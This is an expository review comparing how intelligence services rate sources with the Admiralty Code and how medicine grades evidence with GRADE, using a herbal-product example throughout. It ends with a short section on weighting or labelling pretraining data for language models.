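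But the rule is hard to follow exactly. Samet points out that when an officer has no other information about a report, its expected accuracy equals the reliability of its source. The two ratings will also correlate over many reports, because sources earn an A by sending information that proves true. Officers can still judge them separately, as a teacher can mark spelling and argument separately even if good spellers tend to argue well. Kelly and colleagues criticise similar advice from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which has analysts assign probability and confidence independently. An estimate of 99% leaves so little room for error that "low confidence" in it makes no sense.

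### The herbal product, rated

To rate the seven documents about the herbal product, an officer needs to know the sources' track records. Suppose the registry's earlier figures have mostly held up, the three news sites are right most of the time, and the maker has issued some accurate statements and many misleading ones. The officer has never come across the doctor before. On the question of whether the product injures the liver, the officer might rate the documents like this:

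| Document | Rating | Grounds for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | B3 | The doctor's post agrees; the maker's trial and denial do not |
| Doctor's post | F3 | The registry agrees; the maker's trial and denial do not |
| Three news articles | B3 each | They repeat the post, so they confirm nothing |
| Maker's trial | D5 | The registry and the doctor contradict it, and only the maker's own denial agrees |
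| Maker's denial | D5 | The registry and the doctor contradict it, and only the maker's own trial agrees |

If someone established that the doctor's three patients are not in the registry, the post and the registry would confirm each other. Both numbers could then improve to 1, since the trial was too small to contradict them.

An officer who missed the copying would count each news article as confirmation of the other two and mark all three B1. Even with the right number, the copies look better than the original (B3 against F3) because the letter rates the site that published the article, although the doctor made the observation.

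A single rating does not fit the maker's trial. The trial gets a 5 as evidence that the product is harmless, but the narrower statement that nobody in the trial suffered a liver injury deserves a 2, because nothing contradicts it. Langlois and Seignobos would have judged the two statements separately. The trial also gets the same D as a press statement, although a randomised trial is much harder for the maker to skew.

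### How officers use the scale

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) collected ratings from US Army field exercises. Samet reports that fewer than half of the messages carried any rating. Of the 695 pairs the researchers analysed, 87% matched exactly (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone made up 74%. Icard reports that more than half of the 36 possible pairs, including A5 and E1, never appeared. When the two grades differed, the officers gave the source the better grade in 75 cases and the information the better grade in 12.

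Reliable sources do send more accurate information, so the two parts of the rating should sometimes match. But when three quarters of all ratings are the same pair, habit is a more likely explanation than hundreds of separate judgements. An analyst also learns little from a grade that most reports receive.

In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the instructors' answers. The officers gave a different letter about 15% of the time and a different number 49% of the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not help. The instructors may also have been wrong, so these figures measure agreement with the instructors, not accuracy. It makes sense that the number was harder, because the officer has to compare the report with everything else known about the subject.

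Samet studied how officers interpret ratings that someone else has assigned. His participants were 37 captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence, 21 of whom had used the scale before, typically for about a year. The captains did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded 12 other officers because some of their answers were incoherent.

In the guessing task, the captains were told that a computer fault had deleted half of each rating. Ten treated the two halves as unrelated and considered every possible missing grade equally likely. The other 27 expected the grades to match, so if a source was rated C, they thought a 3 was most likely. When Samet asked the captains directly whether they could judge the two independently, 24 of the 37 said no.

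In another task, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and they had a report for each. One report had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 and C1. Over 100 such choices, the captains favored the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

Samet also asked how likely an event was if a report of it carried a given rating. The average answers were:

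| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

Lowering the number rating by one step reduced the estimate about as much as lowering the letter rating by two. The captains largely agreed on the order of the 25 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains, but they disagreed widely about the probabilities. When Samet asked about each label by itself, answers ranged from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". The ratings therefore show an analyst which of two reports a colleague trusts more, but not how much the colleague trusts either.

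Kelly and colleagues cite 1978 work by Miron, Patten and Halpin suggesting that people who assign ratings use the source as a clue to the credibility of the information, but not the reverse. Samet's captains, by contrast, were reading finished ratings and relied mainly on the number. If both habits are common, the source's reputation influences the number one officer assigns, and the next officer gives that number extra weight, believing it to be a judgement of the content.

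### When the letter and the number disagree

Pairs such as A5 and E1 are the reason for having two ratings, since one would be enough if they always matched. Samet's captains gave E1 an average of 75% and A5 an average of 38%, and they disagreed more about E1 than about any other pair. The high figure for E1 is reasonable if the confirmation is independent, because the analyst then hardly needs to rely on the unreliable source.

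*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports two small experiments in which intelligence analysts estimated how likely information was to be accurate, given its letter and number. Mandel and colleagues, unlike Samet, found no sign that the analysts gave the number more weight than the letter. The analysts also saw some ratings twice, and their two estimates were closer for A1 and E5 than for A5 and E1, which suggested that conflicting grades make people less consistent.

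Kelly and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, tested this again with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Most of the analysts already knew the scales, but few of the others did. Each person saw six ratings with no report attached. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to mark how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each rating would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered the trustworthiness question once and the others twice.

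Better letters and better numbers both raised the scores people gave, and a good number helped more when the source was also good. Whether A5 or E1 scored higher depended on the question. The analysts thought E1 information slightly more likely to be accurate but A5 information more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information and not the source. The difference in accuracy did not appear among the public, or among the analysts for milder conflicts such as A3 against C1. The preference for the better source on trustworthiness was more robust, appearing in all three comparisons among the analysts and in two of the three among the public.

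The choice of word matters when collecting such judgements, because "accurate" and "trustworthy" sound interchangeable but can produce opposite rankings. Perceived accuracy was the better predictor of whether people would use the information, and it predicted this in both groups for all four ratings that Kelly and colleagues examined.

The idea that conflict between the two ratings makes people's estimates erratic did not hold up when Kelly and colleagues re-examined it. People give extreme estimates for matching pairs such as A1 and E5, and the formula in the 2023 study tends to produce smaller errors for extreme estimates. Kelly and colleagues replaced it with a formula that slightly penalises extreme estimates. With the new formula, the analysts' repeated estimates were most consistent for mild mismatches such as A3 and least consistent for matching pairs. When Kelly and colleagues rescored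 the 2023 data, the average error was 0.20 for mild mismatches, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.30 for matching pairs.

The new formula is biased in the opposite direction, so it cannot settle the question either. A fairer comparison uses C3, whose letter and number match but which draws middling estimates, as A5 and E1 do. In the rescored data, the errors were 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They also note that in practice people would see a report along with its rating, which may be why Samet's captains, who had some context about camps and an enemy, put more weight on the number.

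### Criticisms and proposed repairs

Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* that methods of this kind mask the subjectivity of intelligence work when they ought to guide it. A rating of "B2" is one officer's opinion, but it looks like a measurement. Several features of the code make this hard to see.

The definitions don't specify where "minor" doubt ends or how often "most of the time" is. Icard cites a study by Johnson in which officers interpreted "probable" as anything from 10% to 99%. Because the levels have no stated probabilities, nobody can check whether reports rated 2 prove true as often as they should.

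Each source also gets a single reliability letter that covers all subjects. A harbour clerk may be excellent on ship movements and worthless on politics, but the clerk's reports on both would carry the same B. Samet suggested keeping a separate reliability rating for each category of information that a regular source supplies.

The number mixes the plausibility of a report with how many other people reported the same thing. A lone eyewitness can never get better than a 2, however careful the account, even though a popular rumour may get a 1. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other about something highly improbable. Under the definitions, such a report could be both a 1 and a 5.

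Irwin and Mandel propose replacing rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that suit the context, and they drew up questions for analysts to ask themselves routinely. This brings intelligence work closer to the historians' method, which is slow and depends on individual judgement. In later work, which Kelly and colleagues mention, Mandel and Irwin suggest combining many people's judgements, though this would not remove mistakes that everyone shares.

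Samet preferred that the officer give a single number, the probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source. "70%" means much the same to every reader, in any language, and a computer can use it directly. Calibration can also be tested, since about 70% of the reports given that number should prove true. Samet would still have kept a running record of each source's reliability, to help choose sources and to serve as the best guess when nothing else was known about a report. He warned that officers might find it very hard to produce well-calibrated numbers.

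A single number is also harder to correct if a source later turns out to have invented its reports. An analyst who has only "70%" cannot tell how far to lower it, while one who has "A3" at least knows that the A is wrong. Samet's captains favoured a single scale by 21 to 16, and most of them blamed any problems on the officers, not the scale.

Icard wants to change how officers use the existing code, but grants that it covers the two things that matter most, offers five levels of each, and lets officers abstain. Samet counted abstention as a weakness, because the grades for it, F and 6, make it easy for officers to avoid difficult evaluations. But if officers had to choose a grade without any evidence, that grade would look as well supported as the rest.

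### A procedure that starts from credibility

Icard proposes to keep both ratings and drop the demand that they be independent. The procedure, L(intel), is a logic of belief revision, a set of formal rules for how beliefs should change when new information arrives. It starts with the message's content. A formal model ranks the possible situations from most to least plausible, given what the officer already knows, and this ranking determines the message's degree of credibility, from 1 to 6. The source's letter then adjusts this degree to produce a revised score. Two messages that both start as a 3 can end up with different scores if one came from a B source and the other from an E source.

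The officer therefore arrives at one score, as Samet wanted, without having to state a probability. The procedure also reduces the risk of counting the source twice, because the officer uses the letter only in the second step, provided that they actually judged the content first.

Icard also uses L(intel) to sort messages into nine types. Readers tend to treat A to C and 1 to 3 as favourable grades, D and E and 4 and 5 as unfavourable, and F and 6 as neutral. These groups form nine letter-number combinations, and Icard links each to a type of message according to whether its content is true and its source honest. A false message is misinformation if its source is honest and an "objective lie" if its source is dishonest. Icard calls a true message from a dishonest source a "subjective lie". The other types, such as omissions and half-truths, involve vague content or an evasive source.

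Icard ranks the nine types by quality and reports that the scores from L(intel) agree with the ranking. Misinformation ranks above the subjective lie, because the honest source is only mistaken while the liar intends to deceive. In the code, this puts A5 above E1. Yet Samet's captains, whose preference for credibility is one of Icard's main reasons for the procedure, put E1 far above A5. Icard's order makes sense for deciding which source to keep working with, but it is a poor guide to what to believe, since the subjective lie is true and the misinformation is false.

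The premise that people give credibility more weight than reliability is less secure than it looked in 1975. Mandel and colleagues found no such preference, and Kelly and colleagues found it for accuracy only when their analysts compared A5 with E1. Even if everyone gave credibility more weight, that would not show they were right to do so. Researchers would have to collect many rated reports and later check which ones proved true. None of these experiments did so. They measured whether officers agreed with one another, with their instructors or with their own earlier answers. Kelly and colleagues suggest that future studies compare the Admiralty Code with Icard's nine types, but the comparison they propose is of how consistently people use each system and how useful they find it.

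### What a rating leaves out

The code doesn't record where a source got its information. An officer must work out whether the confirming sources are independent before assigning a 1, but the analyst receives only the 1 and cannot check the reasoning. Suppose three informants in different cities read the same newspaper article and each reports its contents to a different officer. Each officer finds two other reports that agree and marks their own informant's report as confirmed. The analyst now has three confirmed reports that all come from one article.

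The system also has no rule for combining ratings, so an analyst who holds the B3, the F3 and the two D5s about the herbal product has to invent one. Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because independent reports that agree strengthen each other. A rating does not show how much a report bears on the question. The D5 on the maker's trial, for example, does not show that the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm.

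The letter is based on a source's past record, so it can't show when a reliable source passes on a falsehood in good faith. Icard's category of misinformation covers this case, but an officer can apply it only after learning that the message is false. An adversary who wants to mislead an intelligence service has good reason to work through the sources the service trusts most. If the adversary deceives two of them separately, their reports will confirm each other, and both may reach the analyst rated A1.

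The same thing can happen without an adversary. Suppose the doctor's three patients had bought counterfeit pills in the maker's packaging, and so had many of the people in the registry. The doctor and the registry would both wrongly attribute the harm to the maker's product, even though they were honest and careful and neither had copied the other.

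## Medicine's GRADE system from 2000 onward

Medical reviewers who use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) collect the studies relevant to a question, usually pool the results into one estimate, and then rate how much confidence that estimate deserves. An intelligence officer, by contrast, rates one report at a time and leaves the analyst to combine the ratings.

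GRADE replaced many competing grading systems. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, an informal group began work on the shortcomings of those systems in 2000. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, write that GRADE followed an appraisal of 106 systems, none of which could distinguish strong evidence from weak. More than 120 organisations now use or endorse GRADE.

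Over two decades, GRADE's instructions spread across so many articles that users struggled to follow them. In 2025 Gordon Guyatt, one of its developers, and colleagues published a shorter version, Core GRADE, as seven articles in the medical journal *BMJ*. It covers comparisons of one treatment with one alternative. The GRADE working group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE and has its own official manual, the GRADE Book, but both use the same four levels and the same five reasons for lowering a rating.

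### One outcome at a time

A GRADE rating applies to a body of evidence about one outcome, not to an author or document. The same set of trials may give high certainty that a drug relieves pain and very low certainty that it does not harm the liver. Reviewers therefore start by writing down the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome in question. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains the levels roughly as follows.

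| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The reviewers are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different |

The working group has since adopted a stricter definition of certainty, as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. Reviewers must therefore choose the threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives them two options, either no effect or the smallest effect that patients would consider important.

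The choice of threshold can change the grade even when the data stay the same, because it changes the claim that reviewers are rating. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true figure plausibly lies, ran from 6 to 52. If the question is whether the drugs save any lives, the whole range is above the threshold of zero and the rating stays the same. It also stays the same with a threshold of 5 lives per 1,000. But if only a saving of 10 or more lives per 1,000 counts as important, the range crosses the threshold and the rating drops.

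### Starting levels and reasons to rate down

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. Evidence from other studies of treatments starts with a low one, because people who choose a treatment differ from those who do not, often in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating, each by one level or sometimes two.

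Risk of bias concerns errors that push the results in one direction no matter how many patients take part. Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reviewers check, for instance, whether patients were truly assigned to treatment at random, whether patients and staff knew who was getting it, and how many people dropped out. Reviewers label each study low or high risk, then judge the body of evidence as a whole. They usually lower the rating if high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the pooled estimate, with a suggested cut-off of 55% or 65%.

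If studies with a low risk of bias contribute a substantial share of the weight in the combined result, reviewers compare their findings with those of the high-risk studies. In nine trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day, and the high-risk trials by 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower their rating of the evidence. In six trials that gave colostrum to premature babies, the low-risk and high-risk trials found similar effects, which suggested that weaker methods had not distorted the high-risk results, so the reviewers kept all six.

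Reviewers also consider the direction in which a bias would have shifted the results. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, many people knew who was taking it, which should have led them to blame more symptoms on the drug. The trials still found no increase in side effects. Because the bias could only have made the drug look less safe, the reviewers did not lower the rating.

Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. Reviewers lower the rating when the confidence interval crosses their threshold, and they usually lower it by two levels when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They are also wary of large effects in small samples, so they compare the number of participants with the optimal information size, the number a researcher would plan for in a single adequate trial.

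Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) want reviewers to write down possible explanations in advance, ideally no more than three, and to predict the direction of each difference. Otherwise a reviewer could search the data until some subgroup appeared to explain the disagreement. The predictions can be wrong. Reviewers of HIV treatment in people with tuberculosis expected early treatment to do worse in patients with low immune-cell counts, but the results tended in the opposite direction.

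Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody drugs that reduced deaths from covid-19 in trials in 2020 and 2021. When the omicron variant took over, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it poorly. The trials became very indirect evidence about current patients, even though nothing about how they were conducted had changed.

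Publication bias arises when studies stay unpublished because of their results. Reviewers look for gaps in a funnel plot, a chart of each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the pooled estimate, so a lack of small unfavourable studies suggests publication bias. But weaker methods in small studies can produce the same pattern, and statistical tests for uneven scatter need at least ten studies. Reviewers therefore report publication bias only as "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

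### Reasons to rate up

Reviewers can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence above low if nothing has already lowered it. One of Core GRADE's two main reasons for raising it is a large effect. Reviewers consider adding one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. These cut-offs come from modelling studies which found that hidden differences between patients are unlikely to produce effects that big. For instance, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which justifies one extra level.

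The other reason is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect. This can mislead, as when several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

### From certainty to a recommendation

Guideline panels grade the evidence and decide what to recommend in separate steps. In *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), the panel bases its recommendation on benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Cost, feasibility and fairness matter mainly when the panel is deciding for a whole population. The panel makes a strong recommendation when the balance is clear and a conditional one when it is less clear.

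Panels generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. In one exception, the World Health Organization strongly recommended against the covid-19 antibody treatments once omicron had spread, even though its evidence was very indirect. Neither historians nor intelligence officers have an equally explicit step between judging evidence and acting on it.

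### The herbal product, domain by domain

A reviewer would turn the question about the herbal product into a comparison: among adults, does taking it rather than not taking it increase liver injury? Only three of the seven documents contain observations of patients. The reviewer would exclude the news articles and the maker's denial, so the copies wouldn't affect the answer.

The trial and the registry have different designs, so the reviewer rates them separately. Suppose the trial concealed who would get which pill, followed everyone and tested everyone's blood. Suppose also that liver injury is three times as common among the registry's users as among non-users, and that the reviewer finds this estimate precise enough.

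| | Maker's trial | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | Low |
| Risk of bias | No change | Down one, unless the analysis allows for illness before the first dose |
| Imprecision | Down two | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change: only one study | No change: only one study |
| Indirectness | No change, if people took it for as long as ordinary users do | No change |
| Publication bias | Down one: a single small trial from the maker | Undetected |
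| Rating up | None | Up one for the large effect, if nothing has lowered the rating |
| Certainty | Very low | Very low, or moderate if the analysis allows for earlier illness |

The trial loses two levels for imprecision because a true injury rate as high as about 3 in 100 could still produce no injuries among 100 users. The same uncertainty applies to the dummy-pill group, so the product could cause many injuries or even prevent some. A trial would need roughly 47,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one injury per 1,000 people to two.

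The registry's grade depends mostly on whether the extra injuries could be due to users already feeling ill. If the registry's staff recorded everyone's health beforehand and the analysis adjusted for it, the threefold risk could raise the evidence to moderate. The evidence would almost certainly stay at very low if the registry contained only users and took its comparison figure from elsewhere.

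The doctor's post is a case series, a description of treated patients with no comparison group. GRADE initially rates such evidence as low and nearly always downgrades it to very low. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. In a database of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Perforation is so rare without a colonoscopy that they consider this evidence as sound as evidence from rigorous trials. The doctor's three patients do not qualify for the exception, because viruses and alcohol also injure livers.

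A historian or an intelligence officer would give some weight to the agreement between the doctor and the registry, if the two had no patients in common. Core GRADE lets reviewers raise their rating of the evidence because an effect is large or grows with the dose, but not because a different kind of evidence agrees with it.

If the product's active ingredient is also a medicine for another illness, the reviewer could check whether large trials of that medicine counted liver injuries. Guyatt and colleagues expect a drug's side effects to be similar whatever it treats, so they would lower the certainty of such evidence by one level or not at all. Reviewers comparing heart valves for dialysis patients used indirect evidence in a similar way. Mechanical valves require blood thinners, so the reviewers used five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients. Bleeding was about three times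 as common with warfarin, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this finding as moderate after lowering it for indirectness.

A panel might conditionally recommend against a product that offers little benefit, even if the evidence against it is of very low certainty. The same evidence would carry less weight against the only effective treatment for a serious disease.

### Where the identity of the source counts

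Guyatt and colleagues list 14 items to check for risk of bias in a trial. None concerns who paid for the trial, who wrote it up or whether the researchers' earlier results held up, so a company trial and a university trial with the same safeguards get the same assessment. GRADE has no equivalent of the letter that rates a source's reliability in the intelligence code.

GRADE considers funding when assessing publication bias. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to consider lowering the rating when all the available studies are small and industry sponsored most or all of them. For example, a review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found large benefits in 11 studies, but industry had sponsored all of them and the largest had only 234 participants.

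The suspicion is well founded. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 positive results and 3 that were not. For the antidepressant reboxetine, published data overstated the benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

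This arrangement is sensible because a drug's maker has little room to influence a trial's results when chance decides who gets the drug and nobody knows who is taking it. The maker can still hide a trial it dislikes, though. Reviewers also usually know about the randomization and blinding only from the published paper, which the maker may have paid for. The procedure therefore reduces reviewers' need to trust the source but does not eliminate it.

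### How far raters agree

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group judged the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Discussing the evidence in pairs and submitting a joint rating did not improve agreement further.

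The members' low score is striking because experts relying on intuition agreed no better than students did. Some of the later gain may have come from looking at the same evidence a second time. Several of GRADE's developers also co-wrote the paper.

Reviewers agreed less in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015). Thirteen professional reviewers from the United States, Canada and Austria rated 160 bodies of evidence in pairs, and their agreement was 0.56. Six of the 13 had used GRADE for no more than five reviews. The study used a version of GRADE from US research centres that calls the lowest grade "insufficient".

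*Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) tested GRADE on harder material, network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once by linking trials that share a treatment. Agreement among 13 assessors ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, though these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they use a different statistic. The median time to assess a network ranged from 160 to 481 minutes, which helps to explain the interest in software and language models that assign GRADE ratings.

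Across these studies, trained people show moderate to substantial agreement. They agree more than people who rely on intuition, but two competent teams can still publish different grades for the same evidence.

### Whether grades predict which estimates last

Raters can agree on a grade and still be wrong. Medical researchers can test their grades in a way that historians seldom can, because new trials are published regularly. If high-certainty estimates are close to the truth, later evidence should rarely change them.

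Gartlehner and colleagues took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane systematic reviews had graded as high. They reconstructed earlier versions of each, for example after the first four or six trials, and their reviewers graded the resulting 160 bodies of evidence without seeing the final result. They called an early estimate stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. They tried three definitions of "similar".

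In an earlier survey, 208 people who produce or use reviews had said what share of estimates at each grade they expected to stay stable. They trusted high grades too much, expecting at least 86% of those estimates to stay stable when only 71% or 76% did, depending on the definition. For the lowest grade they expected at most 33%, which was too little trust, since 54% stayed stable even under the strictest definition. Moderate grades matched expectations.

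The grades were also poor at distinguishing estimates that lasted from those that did not. In pairs with one of each, the estimate that lasted had the higher grade 56% to 58% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. When Gartlehner and colleagues later replaced the expected figures with those in the experts' ranges that best fitted the results, calibration became satisfactory under two of the three definitions. But choosing expectations after seeing the results is bound to improve the fit.

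Several features of the study make its findings less certain. Only 17 of the 160 bodies of evidence received a high grade, so the difference between 71% and 76% is a single case. Every early estimate came from a topic whose evidence was eventually graded high, and the trials behind that estimate were also included in the final one. Both of these probably made the low grades look more stable than low-grade evidence usually is. All the studies were randomised trials, so the results cannot show whether GRADE is right to start other kinds of study at a low grade.

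In a 2022 study, Djulbegovic and colleagues compared 207 original Cochrane reviews with their later updates. Evidence rated low or very low had about twice the odds of rising to moderate or high as evidence rated moderate or high had of falling to low or very low. No moderate or high rating fell to very low. Yet the average change in the estimated effect was about the same whether certainty rose or fell. They think this challenges current methods of appraisal. The comparison was weak because ratings fell in only 16 reviews, and because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

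*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) looked at how much the estimates themselves changed in 150 updated reviews.

| Certainty before the update | Reviews | Same direction and significance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% |

High-certainty estimates typically changed by only 6%. Estimates in the three lower grades changed more, but with no clear order among the grades. Very low-certainty estimates may look better than they should on this measure, since an imprecise result that was not statistically significant can easily stay that way.

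The 93% and the 71% to 76% that Gartlehner and colleagues found come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Gartlehner and colleagues also required the size of the effect to stay similar, and they compared early evidence with a much fuller record. Both studies suggest that GRADE's four labels distinguish fewer than four levels of reliability in practice. A "high" rating deserves considerable trust, but a "moderate" rating may not be much more reliable than a "very low" one.

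Stability is also only a proxy for accuracy, because if every new trial has the same flaw as the old ones, the estimate will stay the same and still be wrong.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Nothing shows that a serious risk of bias should lower a rating by exactly as much as a wide confidence interval, or that either should lower it by one level. Reviewers also set different cut-offs within each domain. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that called a study high-risk after one failed item, another that required two failed items out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two failed items reasonable and anything higher questionable, but admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They ask reviewers to state their cut-off and the reason for it.

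The 2024 study gives some support to simply counting problems. Estimates kept their direction and significance in 93% of reviews with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three, a more orderly pattern than the grades themselves produced. However, most of the drop comes with the first limitation, while a simple count gives each limitation equal weight.

Critics also question the high rank of randomised trials. The philosopher John Worrall has argued that randomisation does not guarantee balanced groups in any given trial, and Nancy Cartwright has argued that a trial's result may not carry over to other patients. GRADE partly addresses both points, since confidence intervals allow for chance imbalances and its indirectness criterion covers differences between patients. Its developers also accept that some treatments need no trial. Patients with diabetic ketoacidosis almost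 always did badly without insulin and do so much better with it that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile.

The starting level is partly a convention. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing non-randomised studies, can start all evidence at high, then lower the rating under "risk of bias" for differences between patients. *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy for Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review, used this approach. Guyatt and colleagues say both routes should lead to the same final grade, but they prefer the simpler one, which starts non-randomised studies at low, because teams often misuse ROBINS-I. Ranking trials above non-randomised studies matters most for rare harms, where trials are often too small to help and the best evidence may be a registry that starts two levels down.

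GRADE's developers concede that the system is subjective. BMJ Best Practice states that nobody can apply it mechanically and that two people may reasonably reach different conclusions. But the system is transparent, because reviewers publish their reasons and a reader who disagrees can see at which step their judgments differ.

Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions* includes a question from a reviewer who felt that GRADE was rating a single trial with only a handful of events too highly. The reply was that ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", meaning their informed overall impressions, and that if the grade seemed too high, the reviewer must have applied GRADE wrongly. It then listed ways to reach a lower grade, such as taking off three levels for imprecision or suspecting that some studies went unpublished.

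This makes the procedure partly circular, since a rater can choose deductions to fit a conclusion they have already reached. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Mustafa and colleagues, who found that the working group's own members agreed poorly when they relied on overall impressions. Still, an impression formed after working through five domains is better informed than a first glance, and a purely mechanical rule would have overrated that tiny trial. But if the overall impression determines the final rating, some of the agreement that the procedure creates may be lost.

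*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a 2025 letter to the *BMJ*, argues that GRADE often lends credibility to flawed trials when it should expose them. Its main example is breast cancer screening, but the letter acknowledges that GRADE is not formally applied there, so the example does not show that GRADE caused the problem. The general danger is still real, because a reader who sees only the word "high" has to trust that someone examined the trials properly.

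### What GRADE leaves out

GRADE reviewers rate an estimate, not the individual statements it is built on. They take claims such as "Nobody in the trial suffered a liver injury" and "these three patients took this product" from the study reports, whereas a historian would examine each one.

GRADE also has no procedure for unknown sources. A reviewer who finds an anonymous post about liver injuries can treat it as a case series and rate it very low, but would give the same grade to a post by a named hospital specialist. GRADE has almost no place to record who is speaking, which is the first thing recorded in the intelligence code.

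Fraud is a more serious gap, because none of the five domains covers whether the patients existed. An invented trial that reports perfect randomisation, complete follow-up and careful blinding would appear to have a low risk of bias. When researchers removed retracted trials from 3,902 published meta-analyses, the pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of them. Fraud accounts for only part of this, because journals also retract trials for honest mistakes.

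Finally, GRADE rates only the findings of reviews of many studies. The working group has extended it beyond treatments to the accuracy of tests and to findings from interviews and similar research, but every version has this limit. GRADE doesn't help establish who fired first at Lexington, who owns a website or whether a minister resigned this morning, because there may be only a few reports on such questions and no studies.

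## Training language models on data that carries source labels or weights

In ordinary pretraining, a sentence from a medical journal counts exactly as much as a sentence from a spam page. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives only partial support to the idea that this does little harm because false statements often contradict one another while true ones agree. A small model trained on contradictory data gave 59% of its probability to the correct completions. But when the false statements followed a single coherent rule, models of all sizes tested failed to favour the truth in all but one of the set-ups. Advertising and propaganda are often coherent in this way, so a developer who wants a model to learn more from good sources has to intervene.

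### Four ways to intervene

Developers can filter out poor documents, give documents different weights, remove duplicates, or label each document with its source. Filtering and duplicate removal are themselves simple kinds of weighting, so one formula covers all three:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) / Σ wᵢ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and wᵢ for the weight of document i. The loss ℓᵢ measures how badly the model predicts that document. It is the sum of −log p over the document's tokens (words and word fragments), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the parameters to make L small, so a document with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as one with a weight of 1.

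A filter gives a weight of 1 to the documents it keeps and 0 to the rest. Duplicate removal keeps one of k identical copies, which has the same effect as giving each copy a weight of 1/k. A developer can also show the model some documents more often than others, which on average has the same effect as weighting their loss. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes developers who sampled web pages according to a quality score but included some low-scoring pages in case the score was biased.

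A source label does not change a document's weight in training. The label comes before the document, and the model learns to predict the text given that label.

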